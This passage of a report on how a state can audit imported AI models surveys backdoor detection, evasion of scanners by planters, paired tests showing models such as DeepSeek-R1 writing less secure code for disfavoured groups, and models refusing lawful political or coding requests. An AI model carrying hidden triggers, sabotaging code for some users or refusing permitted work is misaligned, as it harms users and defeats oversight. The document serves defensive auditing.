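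The programme also found what it calls natural trojans. A model can learn a false shortcut from untampered data, for example that cows always stand on grass, and an attacker who discovers the shortcut can use it like a planted trigger. In one model with no planted trigger, which classified overhead images of places, accuracy on military facilities differed sharply for pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning. An importing state that found and confirmed a trigger in a model would therefore still not have proof that anyone had put it there. However, the evidence is mostly from image models. The report's chapter on natural trojans in language models examines backdoors that researchers planted, and leaves the natural kind to future work.

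Reese and colleagues also tested simple detectors that monitor a language model's internal activity while it runs. On average, these were very good at detecting that a backdoor had just been triggered, scoring 0.935. But the researchers had to train each detector on examples containing the trigger, so it could detect only a backdoor that somebody had already found. The programme also found no way to remove a backdoor and be sure that nothing remained.

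### Microsoft's three signatures

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that works without a clean version of the model or prior knowledge of what the backdoor does. It relies on three signs. The first is the imprecision already described. The second is that poisoned models tend to leak the examples used to poison them. If an inspector gives such a model only the formatting markers that normally open a conversation, it often produces pieces of its training data, and poisoned examples turn up more often than clean ones.

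The third sign is in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input influences the next word. The words of a prompt normally influence one another, but in a poisoned model the trigger's tokens are influenced mainly by one another and hardly at all by the rest of the prompt. The trigger also makes the output far more predictable, because a poem about joy could begin in many ways, while the planted reply has a fixed opening.

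The scanner first collects leaked text and picks out fragments that recur. It then scores each fragment, alone and in combination, for the attention pattern and the loss of randomness. Finally, it returns a ranked list of likely triggers. The scanner only has to run the model, which takes much less compute than training it.

AI News (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88 per cent) with a backdoor that produces a fixed reply, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed working triggers for most of a smaller group of models that wrote insecure code. Because only 13 clean models were tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent, by the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule.

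Microsoft says that the scanner works best on fixed replies, may miss other kinds of backdoor and should be only one defence among several. An outside experiment suggests that the leakage step is weak when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Of 512 text samples drawn from the model without a prompt, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. The experiment tested only the leakage step, on a kind of trigger that Microsoft had not claimed to cover, but an attacker could choose that kind.

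A ministry could run a scanner like this on a model it had downloaded, without asking anyone's permission. However, the largest model in Microsoft's experiments had 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many.

### ToxScreen

Most research on backdoors gives the inspector help that a real one would lack. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that help. They built about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their inspector has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or trusted earlier version, and doesn't know whether the model is backdoored. A state that imports an open-weight model is in almost the same position.

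Three methods that searched for the trigger by calculation never found it. They repeatedly produced jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model drop its refusals whether or not anyone has tampered with it. The researchers did better with a cruder method, adding each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranking the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

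That result makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list of candidates. A real inspector could still try every token in the vocabulary, which would take about 15 million runs for 100,000 tokens. But a trigger can also be a phrase or a topic, and nobody can list every phrase, let alone every topic.

False alarms were also a problem. In tests, 97 per cent of random tokens made one model label dangerous requests as safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th, behind ordinary jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues partly solved this by measuring how each string acted on the weights responsible for the behaviour, since planted triggers tended to suppress them in a way that jailbreaks did not. They also argue that a model that almost any string can subvert is suspicious in itself.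 A state would have reason to reject such a model even if nothing had been planted in it.

The researchers also made a model drop its refusals when Joe Biden was mentioned, and found that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama worked too, up to 97 per cent of the time. An inspector might therefore find a backdoor triggered by one minister's name by testing another's. The stealthiest backdoor in the collection had no added trigger. The model spoke badly of one famous person whenever that person came up. A search through tokens cannot find this unless the inspector already suspects who the target is. An importing state can at least make a good guess, starting with its own leaders and institutions.

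### Comparing a model with its clean predecessor

Inspection is much easier if the state trusts an earlier version of the model. Developers often start from a finished model, called the base, and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for a special purpose. If the base is clean, anything planted must be in the difference between its weights and those of the fine-tuned model.

Khilar's method looks for the trigger in that difference, without running the suspect model. It measures how strongly the changed weights respond to each token in the vocabulary. The raw ranking is almost useless, because every fine-tune of a given base tends to amplify the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore made several clean fine-tunes of the same base (five were enough) and looked for the token that stood out in the suspect model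 compared with them. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". The method identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) turned the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning into a one-page table of the words that the fine-tuning affected most. Bulut then gave a language model the table and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The backdoor made generated code send its requests to the wrong internet address. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2 per cent), the best-measured false-alarm rate of any method here.

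Bulut reports that a simple script did about as well as the language model when given the same page. Running the two models on six sample tasks and comparing their outputs exposed 46 of the 47 backdoors, so reading the weights had no clear advantage. The page revealed none of 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, small add-ons that many developers use instead of full fine-tuning, and none of 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address. An open-weight model that ran locally found none of the 47 when Bulut used it as the reviewer, so a state that copied this method might need a foreign model to do the reviewing.

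In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared several such methods on the same backdoored models. The best one, which translates the difference in weights into words, put a word that named the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. Scoring a method this way requires knowing the right word in advance, so it is a measure for researchers. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger just as highly in the control models, because it had detected that the model had learned to notice the phrase, which is not the same as having a backdoor.

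| Method | Needs a trusted earlier version? | Size of models tested, in parameters | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT (Shen and colleagues) | No | Mostly 7 to 8 billion | Score of 0.98 on 125 models | Counted in the score |
| Microsoft's scanner | No | 270 million to 14 billion | 36 of 41 with fixed replies | 0 of 13 |
| Token look-up (Hughes and colleagues) | No, but the inspector must know the behaviour | 1 to 70 billion | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Many, from jailbreaks |
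| Trigger from weights (Khilar) | Yes, plus about five clean fine-tunes | Under 500 million | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |
| One-page summary (Bulut) | Yes, plus clean fine-tunes | 270 million | 40 of 47, but 0 of 48 adapters | 7 of 320 |
| Weight difference as words (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Yes | 4 billion | 11 of 12 settings | Not a detector |

The last three methods require a trusted earlier version of the model, so they cannot be used on most imported models. Some suppliers publish a base model alongside the finished one, but the same company made both. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoning the pretraining data, the huge amount of text from which the base model learns, to be one of the two main ways to plant a backdoor. They cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models of up to 13 billion parameters. A backdoor planted at that stage would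 be in both versions, so comparing them would not reveal it.

These methods can reveal much about a contractor's changes to a model, but nothing about the original supplier's work. For example, if a ministry downloads an open model and hires a contractor to adapt it to tax law, it can compare the model the contractor returns with the one it downloaded.

### What an alarm is worth

A scanner's hit rate is not the probability that a flagged model has a backdoor, which also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of the models a state considers are backdoored, and that its scanner catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models. Out of 10,000 models:

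| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner raises an alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Scanner finds nothing | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged models have a backdoor, so a flag raises the probability that a model has one from 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. A clean scan lowers it to about 0.1 per cent. With Bulut's rates, a flag would raise the probability to about 28 per cent.

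A state that publicly accused a supplier based on one alarm would therefore usually be wrong. A second alarm from a different method with the same error rates would raise the probability that the accusation was right to about 77 per cent, but only if the two methods' errors were independent. They might not be, because a natural trojan could easily set off both.

A much better follow-up is to test the suspected trigger. Several of these methods produce a candidate phrase, which an inspector can give to the model to see how it responds. If the model abruptly starts sending data to a strange address, the state no longer needs statistics to show that something is wrong. With this test, a false alarm takes up some staff time but does little other harm. A missed backdoor is more serious because nothing prompts anyone to look again.

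The 0.1 per cent figure depends on the 90 per cent hit rate. Researchers measure hit rates on backdoors they planted themselves, usually without trying to hide them from the scanner.

### When the planter knows the scanner

The scanners described here are all public, so a supplier or an intelligence service could run them on a poisoned model before release and adjust the model until it passed.

Khilar tested this against his own method. When he trained models to keep his statistic low, the method found none of the backdoors, although the backdoors still worked every time and the models were as accurate as before. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that every method they compared failed against at least one form of evasion. Hughes and colleagues, however, had mixed results when they tried to train backdoors that left no trace on ordinary inputs. They succeeded with some small models, but one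 kind of backdoor mostly failed to take hold, and the attempt badly damaged every 8-billion-parameter model.

If a planter makes a poisoned model look just like a clean one, the scanner will flag it 5 per cent of the time, the same rate as for clean models, so the scan provides no information. If half of the planters in the example manage this, a clean scan lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1 per cent to only about 0.6 per cent. The planters who manage it are likely to be the well-resourced ones that worry a state most.

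The theoretical limit on detection is stricter. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves two results that people often merge into the claim that nobody can detect backdoors.

Their black-box result covers any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories. In their example, a bank buys a model to approve or refuse loans, and the seller has built in a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Someone with the key can get a loan approved by slightly altering the application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that it contains a hidden valid signature. They prove that, if the signature scheme is secure, an examiner without the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ, even after querying both as many times as is practical.

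The white-box result is stronger but much narrower. An examiner who has every weight and all the training data still cannot efficiently tell a backdoored model from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for only two simple kinds of model: one that uses a technique called random Fourier features, and a neural network with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen units. Each proof assumes that a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. In both cases the planter follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses.

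Neither of those model types resembles a modern language model, so the white-box theorem does not show that a state with a language model's weights is bound to miss a backdoor. Khilar notes that later researchers have extended such results to some image models and to one class of deep networks, where even unlimited computing power would not help the examiner. All of this work assumes that the planter constructs the weights directly. Khilar also cites an argument by the researcher Kaneko that if a planter can only poison the training data, and a model can learn the backdoor from those examples, then an inspector with the weights can reconstruct it. If that is right, weight scans offer some hope of catching an outsider who poisons public data, but much less of catching a supplier, who can set the weights however it likes.

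The black-box theorem should worry customers who have only API access. They often use language models as classifiers, to sort visa applications or flag suspicious payments, and no amount of querying can rule out a backdoor in a classifier. Further training may not remove one either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive it, and Microsoft cites an Anthropic experiment in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove planted behaviour from language models.

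The weights an importing state has downloaded cannot change, so it can scan them again whenever a better method appears. This gives it one advantage over whoever planted a backdoor, because a backdoor that must stay hidden for ten years has to evade scanning methods that nobody has invented yet. However, the state may already have been using the model for years by the time a scan finds the backdoor.

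### Checking the training data

Scanning is weakest against secret loyalties, because there may be no fixed phrase or reply to reconstruct. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits mostly miss secret loyalties confined to narrow circumstances.

They got better results by searching the training data. An AI monitor that rated samples for signs of trouble could pick out poisoned examples even when these were a small share of the data, although it became less precise as the share shrank. This makes sense, because the data contain the planted behaviour in plain language even if a tester never finds the circumstances that trigger it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend filters for suspicious content and records of where each part of the data came from and which model it went into.

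The difficulty for an importing state is getting the data. Suppliers seldom hand over a full training set, which is commercially valuable and may contain material that others own. Hughes and colleagues add that an attacker inside the company might have deleted the poisoned part before anyone asked for the data.

Even if a supplier handed over its training data, the state could not confirm that the data was complete. A supplier that had planted something would leave out the poisoned examples, and the state could not rebuild the model to check. Some poisoned examples would be hard to find even if the supplier disclosed everything. If 250 documents are enough to plant a behaviour, an inspector who reads a random sample of a very large collection will almost certainly miss them.

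Checking training data is most useful where the state controls the training. A ministry that pays a contractor to adapt a model to its work can insist on supplying or approving every training example, run the final training on its own machines, and keep the records. These measures don't reveal any behaviour the supplier may have planted in the original model, but they stop the contractor from adding more.

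## Testing whether a model treats a country's citizens differently

A state can use paired tests to check for unequal treatment even if it has only API access to a model.

Unequal treatment comes in several forms, and a test for one can easily miss the others. A model might refuse a Kenyan's request and grant the same request from a Norwegian. It might help both but make more mistakes for the Kenyan, or write the Kenyan a program that works but is easier to hack. Its answers might lean towards the views of the supplier's government. In Swahili, its answers might be poorer than in English, or its safeguards might work differently.

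Users notice a refusal, but they may not notice a slanted answer or insecure code. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked several generations of Alibaba's Qwen models the same 16 politically sensitive questions in Chinese. A model from April 2025 refused four of them, and two models from February 2026 refused none. But the newer models' answers received the highest possible score for following the Chinese Communist Party's line. An inspector who counted only refusals would have concluded that the models had become more open.

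### How a paired test works

Suppose Kenya's tax authority wants to know whether a model writes less secure code for Kenyans. A paired test goes as follows:

1. Fix the task. The testers write a few hundred coding requests of the kind the authority really makes, such as a function that stores taxpayers' passwords.
2. Vary one detail. One version of each request mentions a tax authority in Kenya and another version mentions one in Norway. Adding an invented country shows whether the model reacts to Kenya or to any place name.
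3. Repeat. A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce secure code once and insecure code the next time.
4. Score blind. Whoever judges the code must not know which country it was for, so the testers remove place names first.
5. Correct for the number of comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, a perfectly fair model still fails one comparison in twenty. Across 18 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 60 per cent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons.

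The second step is harder than it sounds. For *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) rewrote nine coding tasks as realistic requests from industries such as energy and defence. When they audited the prompts, they found that the rewriting had changed the program's input in six tasks and what it had to do in three. They needed a second set of prompts that changed only the vocabulary, for example by replacing "database" with "patient DB".

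The analysis should compare the two results within each pair. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,055 programming puzzles, with and without a description of the user. When the user was described as a non-binary junior developer from India, Gemini failed 78 puzzles that it had solved without the description, and solved 40 that it had failed. The other 937 had the same result both ways, so they provide no evidence about which version did better. If the description made no difference, the 118 puzzles that changed should split about evenly. By McNemar's test, a split at least as lopsided as 78 to 40 would happen by chance about seven times in 10,000, and the result remains statistically significant after correcting for the 18 user descriptions in the study.

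### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a large test of this kind. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. It ran the open weights itself so that filters in DeepSeek's app couldn't affect the results.

The testers wrote 50 coding tasks and added a phrase to the model's standing instructions, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran every task five times in each of 121 configurations, including one with nothing added, which makes 250 runs per configuration and 30,250 per model. A second language model scored the code for security. On 85 answers that a person had also scored, it was 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

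R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time with no phrase added to the prompt, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 per cent. That is the relative increase, and the absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points, or about one extra vulnerable program in twelve. Mentions of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code.

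R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 per cent of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this reasoning often included a plan for a complete solution even when it then refused. No outside filter was running, so the refusals must have come from the model's weights.

I would trust the refusal result more than the Tibet figure, 

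because the comparison behind the Tibet figure is weaker. That comparison changed two things at once, the industrial control system and the place, and CrowdStrike does not give the rate for such systems with no place named. The scoring model's 9 per cent error rate is also larger than the gap. Errors that fall equally on both groups would only blur the difference, but a judge that was harsher on code mentioning Tibet could create one. The Decoder reported different figures from an earlier round in September 2025, with 23 per cent of standard responses flawed and over 42 per cent for the worst-affected group.

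### How many trials it takes

Testers usually accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. For two groups of independent trials with failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and an average rate *p̄*, each group needs:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

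The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent threshold and the 0.84 to the 80 per cent power. Testers need about 414 trials in each group to tell 27.2 per cent from 19 per cent. If they make 100 comparisons and apply the Bonferroni correction, 1.96 becomes 3.48 and each group needs about 985 trials. Halving the gap between the two rates roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

CrowdStrike ran each configuration 250 times. If those runs had been independent, a real gap of this size would have had about a 59 per cent chance of reaching statistical significance, and only about a 10 per cent chance after correcting for 100 comparisons. A gap that does reach significance in such a small sample is likely to be an overestimate, because chance probably made it larger.

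The runs were not independent, though, because they repeated the same 50 tasks. If a model always gets a certain task wrong, running it five times shows little more than running it once. But every configuration used the same tasks, so a task that is equally hard with or without Tibet adds nothing to the gap. This makes a paired comparison more precise than the formula implies.

The state should calculate the gap for each task and measure how much the 50 gaps vary. If their standard deviation is 20 percentage points, the standard error of the average gap is 20 ÷ √50, or 2.8 points, so an average gap of 8.2 points is 2.9 standard errors from zero. That is good evidence for a single comparison, but about 3.5 standard errors are needed after correcting for 100 comparisons. With 200 tasks, the same gap would be 5.8 standard errors from zero. A state with a limited budget should therefore write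 more tasks before it pays for more runs.

CrowdStrike calls several of its results statistically significant, but does not say which test it used or whether it applied any correction, and does not publish the results for each task. If it pooled all the configurations that mention Tibet, its general finding about Tibet rests on much more data than the 27.2 per cent figure does.

### Booz Allen's test of five models

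Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports a much larger effect but gives much less detail. In May 2026 the American government contractor ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. One request was for an internal administration console, either for a US government agency or with no recipient specified.

When the prompt mentioned the government agency, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by about 130 per cent. The scores of MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro rose by 20 per cent or less, Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18 per cent. Kimi also had the lowest vulnerability score overall, below Claude's, which counts against the source report's recommendation to block models by country of origin.

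The models also differed in how often they refused mock US government tasks on subjects sensitive in China, such as a whistleblower platform for Chinese dissidents. MiniMax refused 80 per cent, Qwen3-Coder 54 per cent, Kimi 32 per cent, DeepSeek 8 per cent and Claude 2 per cent. MiniMax also repeatedly refused to check the code of a US weapons system for security flaws.

Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. Its published method omits how it calculated the vulnerability score, the number of trials behind each figure and the margins of error. A rise of 130 per cent could be from one flaw to 2.3, or from ten to 23. The 2,800 trials come to about 560 per model. If Booz Allen spread them evenly over three kinds of task, four descriptions of the user and two languages, each combination had about 23 trials, far too few to measure anything but a very large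 effect.

The report also doesn't give scores for a Chinese or Russian government user, although the trials included Chinese and Russian personas. Without those scores, nobody can tell whether Qwen3-Coder reacted to the United States or to government work in general. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that the company behind the report sells AI evaluation services. That doesn't make the result wrong, but a state should want to see the data before acting on the result.

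### Studies that found no security gap

Two other studies from 2026 looked for similar effects and did not find them. Gupta and colleagues tested Gemini and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, describing users by nationality (Brazilian, Indian or Spanish), gender and experience. They found no systematic pattern in the security of the code. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran compared neutral requests with requests from eight sectors, including government and defence, on six models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. They found no significant difference for any sector.

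| Study | Models | What changed in the prompt | How it counted flaws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | DeepSeek-R1, with Western models for comparison | The customer's sector, place or group | AI judge | 19% at baseline, 27.2% for an industrial control system in Tibet |
| Booz Allen | Four Chinese, one American | US government agency or no customer named | Unpublished scoring rule | From +130% for Qwen3-Coder to −18% for Claude |
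| Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran | Six, from American, Chinese and French companies | The customer's sector, with no country named | Two automatic scanners | 14.0% for neutral requests, 11.4% with a sector, a gap within chance |
| Gupta and colleagues | Two American | The user's nationality, gender and experience | One automatic scanner | No systematic pattern |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Gupta and colleagues tested only American models, and their puzzles came from programming contests, which rarely involve passwords, databases or anything else worth attacking. The scanner flagged 40 of about 20,000 Gemini programs. With so few flaws, even a large relative difference between nationalities would not show up.

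Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran used tasks with real security risks, but did not mention any country. They calculate that they would reliably have detected a gap of about nine percentage points in any one sector, so they could easily have missed one the size of the Tibet gap. Their scanners were also poor at finding some flaws. They manually checked 90 programs from the six tasks in which the scanners had found nothing, and 24 were vulnerable.

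Accuracy is just as easy to misread. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, Gemini solved 1.5 percentage points fewer puzzles on average when told about the user, while GPT-OSS solved 3.4 to 5.7 points more. The GPT-OSS gain may not be real, because the model failed to finish 275 of the neutral puzzles, compared with about 203 for the average user description, and the accuracy figures appear to count unfinished puzzles as wrong. The difference in unfinished puzzles is nearly seven percentage points, which is larger than the gain.

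No study cited here has found that a Chinese model writes worse code for an ordinary importing state such as Kenya or Brazil. The prompts that produced worse code named either the US government or people and places that Beijing regards as political threats.

### Refusals and political slant

Studies of refusals suggest that the subject of a request matters much more than the nationality of the person asking. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the cities and the name of the government. Four Chinese models refused 86 per cent of the requests set in China, 24 per cent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent of those set in invented cities, so they were reacting to China rather than to place names in general.

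Four American models showed the same pattern more weakly, refusing 23 per cent of the requests about China and none of the foreign ones. When Liu and colleagues compared the Chinese and American models overall, they could not show that the Chinese models were more reluctant to answer political requests in particular, as opposed to other harmful requests. The estimated difference was 18 percentage points, but with only four models in each group, chance alone would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time.

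*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models with requests for help in gaining power or taking it from somebody else, swapping the nationalities of the user and the person affected. Swapping the American and Chinese sides changed refusal rates by at most 1.7 percentage points, compared with up to 0.5 for two neutral countries. Models from both countries were slightly more willing to help others take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from others, so there was no sign of suppliers favouring their own side.

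Citizens of an importing state therefore probably face little risk from a model that can identify their nationality. The risk is greater for a foreign ministry that works on Taiwan or a newspaper that covers Xinjiang.

High refusal rates can also come from general caution. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) separates caution from censorship by testing models on 50 factual claims that are critical of China. If a model handles harmless political claims but refuses the ones critical of China, harm prevention doesn't explain the difference. Ten of the 19 models treated the two kinds of claim almost alike, but censorship accounted for part of the low scores of two Chinese companies' models.

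Political slant appears in Western models too. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) gave models identical policies with different countries endorsing them. Claude Sonnet was the most sensitive to Chinese and Russian endorsement of a security policy, and Google's Gemini marked policies down heavily even on an economic question. An importing state that uses an American model to compare infrastructure bids should test it for this slant, since the model might mark down a bid because the bidder is Chinese.

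Small tests are especially unreliable here. Frank first screened 46 models with eight sensitive questions each, and then with 32. On eight questions, Moonshot's Kimi K2 seemed to censor Chinese topics 88 percentage points more than matching Western ones, but on 32 the gap was nine points. Baidu's ERNIE seemed to censor the Western topics more on eight questions, with a gap of −50 points, but on 32 its gap was +74. Amazon's Nova was the only Western model with a large gap, at 38 points.

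### Testing in the national language

If a ministry tests a model in English and then uses it in Swahili, the test results may not carry over. Martorell and colleagues translated their requests into seven other languages, including Swahili and Hindi. Most models refused much more often in some languages than in others, but each had its own pattern, so an average over many models is a poor guide to any one of them. Two of the 24 models produced such poor Swahili that the researchers left them out of the language analysis.

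A model can also withhold help less obviously when asked in another language. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models dodged 23 per cent of political requests in Chinese, for example by referring the user to official channels, but only 2 per cent in English. Frank found that Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered all the sensitive questions in English but refused about a fifth of them in Chinese.

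Safeguards don't always get weaker outside English. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) tests models with dangerous requests in English and Korean, and separately varies whether the scenario is set in Korea. Models were generally less likely to give harmful help in Korean, partly because the test's jailbreak wording worked less well in that language. With direct requests, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean than in English, but open-source models were less safe.

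This study varies language and setting separately, which is a good design for an importing state. Vietnam, for example, could test a model in Vietnamese and in English, with a Vietnamese user and a Thai user in each language. A model that does worse in Vietnamese for both users is weak in the language, while one that does worse for the Vietnamese user in both languages is reacting to nationality.

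Unlike many foreign researchers, the state also has plenty of native speakers to check translations and rate answers. Martorell and colleagues used only AI assistants to check their translations, and Frank found that AI judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) is an example of a test built around one place. It puts ten questions about Taiwan's status to 17 models in Traditional Chinese and English. Ten questions are enough to find topics worth investigating, but too few to rank the models.

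### Deliberate targeting or a side effect

A paired test can show that a model treats people differently, but not why. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave in one narrow way changes its behaviour elsewhere. Training R1 to follow the party line might have given it negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs", leading it to write worse code when a prompt contains them. The Decoder offers a simpler explanation, that the training data may contain less good code from places like Tibet.

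Such accidents do happen. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) reports that one leading model began to hedge and decline to write code when given the identity of a non-programmer, even without an instruction to behave differently. A comparable model from another company hardly changed.

To check whether scarce data explains the difference, testers can compare Tibet with a place that appears just as rarely in programming text but has no dispute with Beijing. If the model still writes worse code for Tibet, scarcity cannot be the whole explanation.

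Testers can also find out at which stage of training a difference appeared, if the supplier publishes the base model. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) asked seven pairs of base and finished models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was neutral as a base model, but the finished version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. Later training moved the model towards its maker's side in six of the seven pairs, and all three Western models moved against China. These were small models, and a preference introduced in later training can be unintended. But the results show that a model's preferences depend on the supplier's own choices and not only on text from the internet.

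*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that corresponds to alignment with the Chinese government, and measures how answers to 30 political questions change when the researchers strengthen or weaken it. An inspector with the model's weights could weaken the same pattern and repeat the coding test. If the gap for Tibet disappeared, that would link the insecure code to the model's political training.

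The type of flaw is also evidence of intent. A saboteur would want code that runs properly but contains a weakness they know how to exploit. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, R1's code for a financial institution in Tibet was not valid PHP, the programming language of the task, so any developer would have noticed. This looks more like carelessness than sabotage. The same subtle flaw appearing repeatedly in code for a single ministry would be far more suspicious.

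The supplier's intent matters when a state decides whether to trust that supplier with anything else, but it matters less to the people whose data leak. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) counts the insecure code as a harm that has already happened, while calling the intent speculative. Whatever the intent, a ministry can protect itself by leaving its name and country out of coding requests and having a person or another tool check the code. But it cannot hide the language it writes in, and some requests, such as one about Kenyan tax law, will always reveal the country.

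## Checking that the model in service is the one that was tested

A weight scan or a paired test describes a model on the day of the test. A supplier that runs the model itself can change it the next day, and often has ordinary reasons to. It may retrain the model to resist a new jailbreak, or compress it by storing each weight with fewer digits (quantisation). It may also send requests to a smaller model at busy times, or rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions added to every user's request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons like these, along with sabotage. In 2025 the Grok chatbot on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt three times. Its maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third.

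Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, each an address where a provider serves one model, every hour for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, about one per endpoint every fourteen months, and none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. None of the companies they asked confirmed a specific change, though one said it makes changes regularly.

Resellers are less reliable. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of unofficial services, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), in which about 46 per cent of endpoints failed an identity check. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

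Model substitution means serving a different or altered model under the name of the one that was tested. Some sellers have done this to save money. An importing state also has to consider a supplier that serves the genuine model to the state's auditors and an altered one to its defence ministry.

### Hashing the weights

A state that holds the weights can detect any change to them with a hash, the digital fingerprint described earlier. A hash is a short number that a public formula computes from the whole file. The common formula SHA-256 produces a hash 256 binary digits long. Changing a single weight changes about half of those digits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The state computes the hash on the day of the test, stores it on a separate machine, and compares it with a newly computed hash whenever the model is loaded.

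A hash covers only the model file, not the system prompt or the software that runs the model. The alterations to Grok were in the system prompt, so a hash of the weights would have matched throughout. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The software that picks each word was skipping the most likely words, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. Serving software can also compress the weights while loading them, after the hash has matched.

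The state should hash the system prompt, the filter settings and the serving software along with the weights, and test them as one system. It cannot do this for a web search tool, whose results change daily, but it can record what the tool returned.

### Statistical tests of an API

If the state has only API access, the supplier could send it the hash of the tested model's file and run a different model. The state can only compare the answers it gets with answers from a reference model. The test starts from the assumption, called the null hypothesis, that both sets of answers come from the same model. Even two samples from the same model will differ somewhat, so the state should reject that assumption only if the two sets differ more than chance would explain.

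Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole replies. They give the API and the reference the same 25 prompts, collect about ten replies to each, and count the positions at which two replies have the same word or character. Their statistic is:

*D* = average match within the reference sample + average match within the API sample − 2 × average match between the two samples

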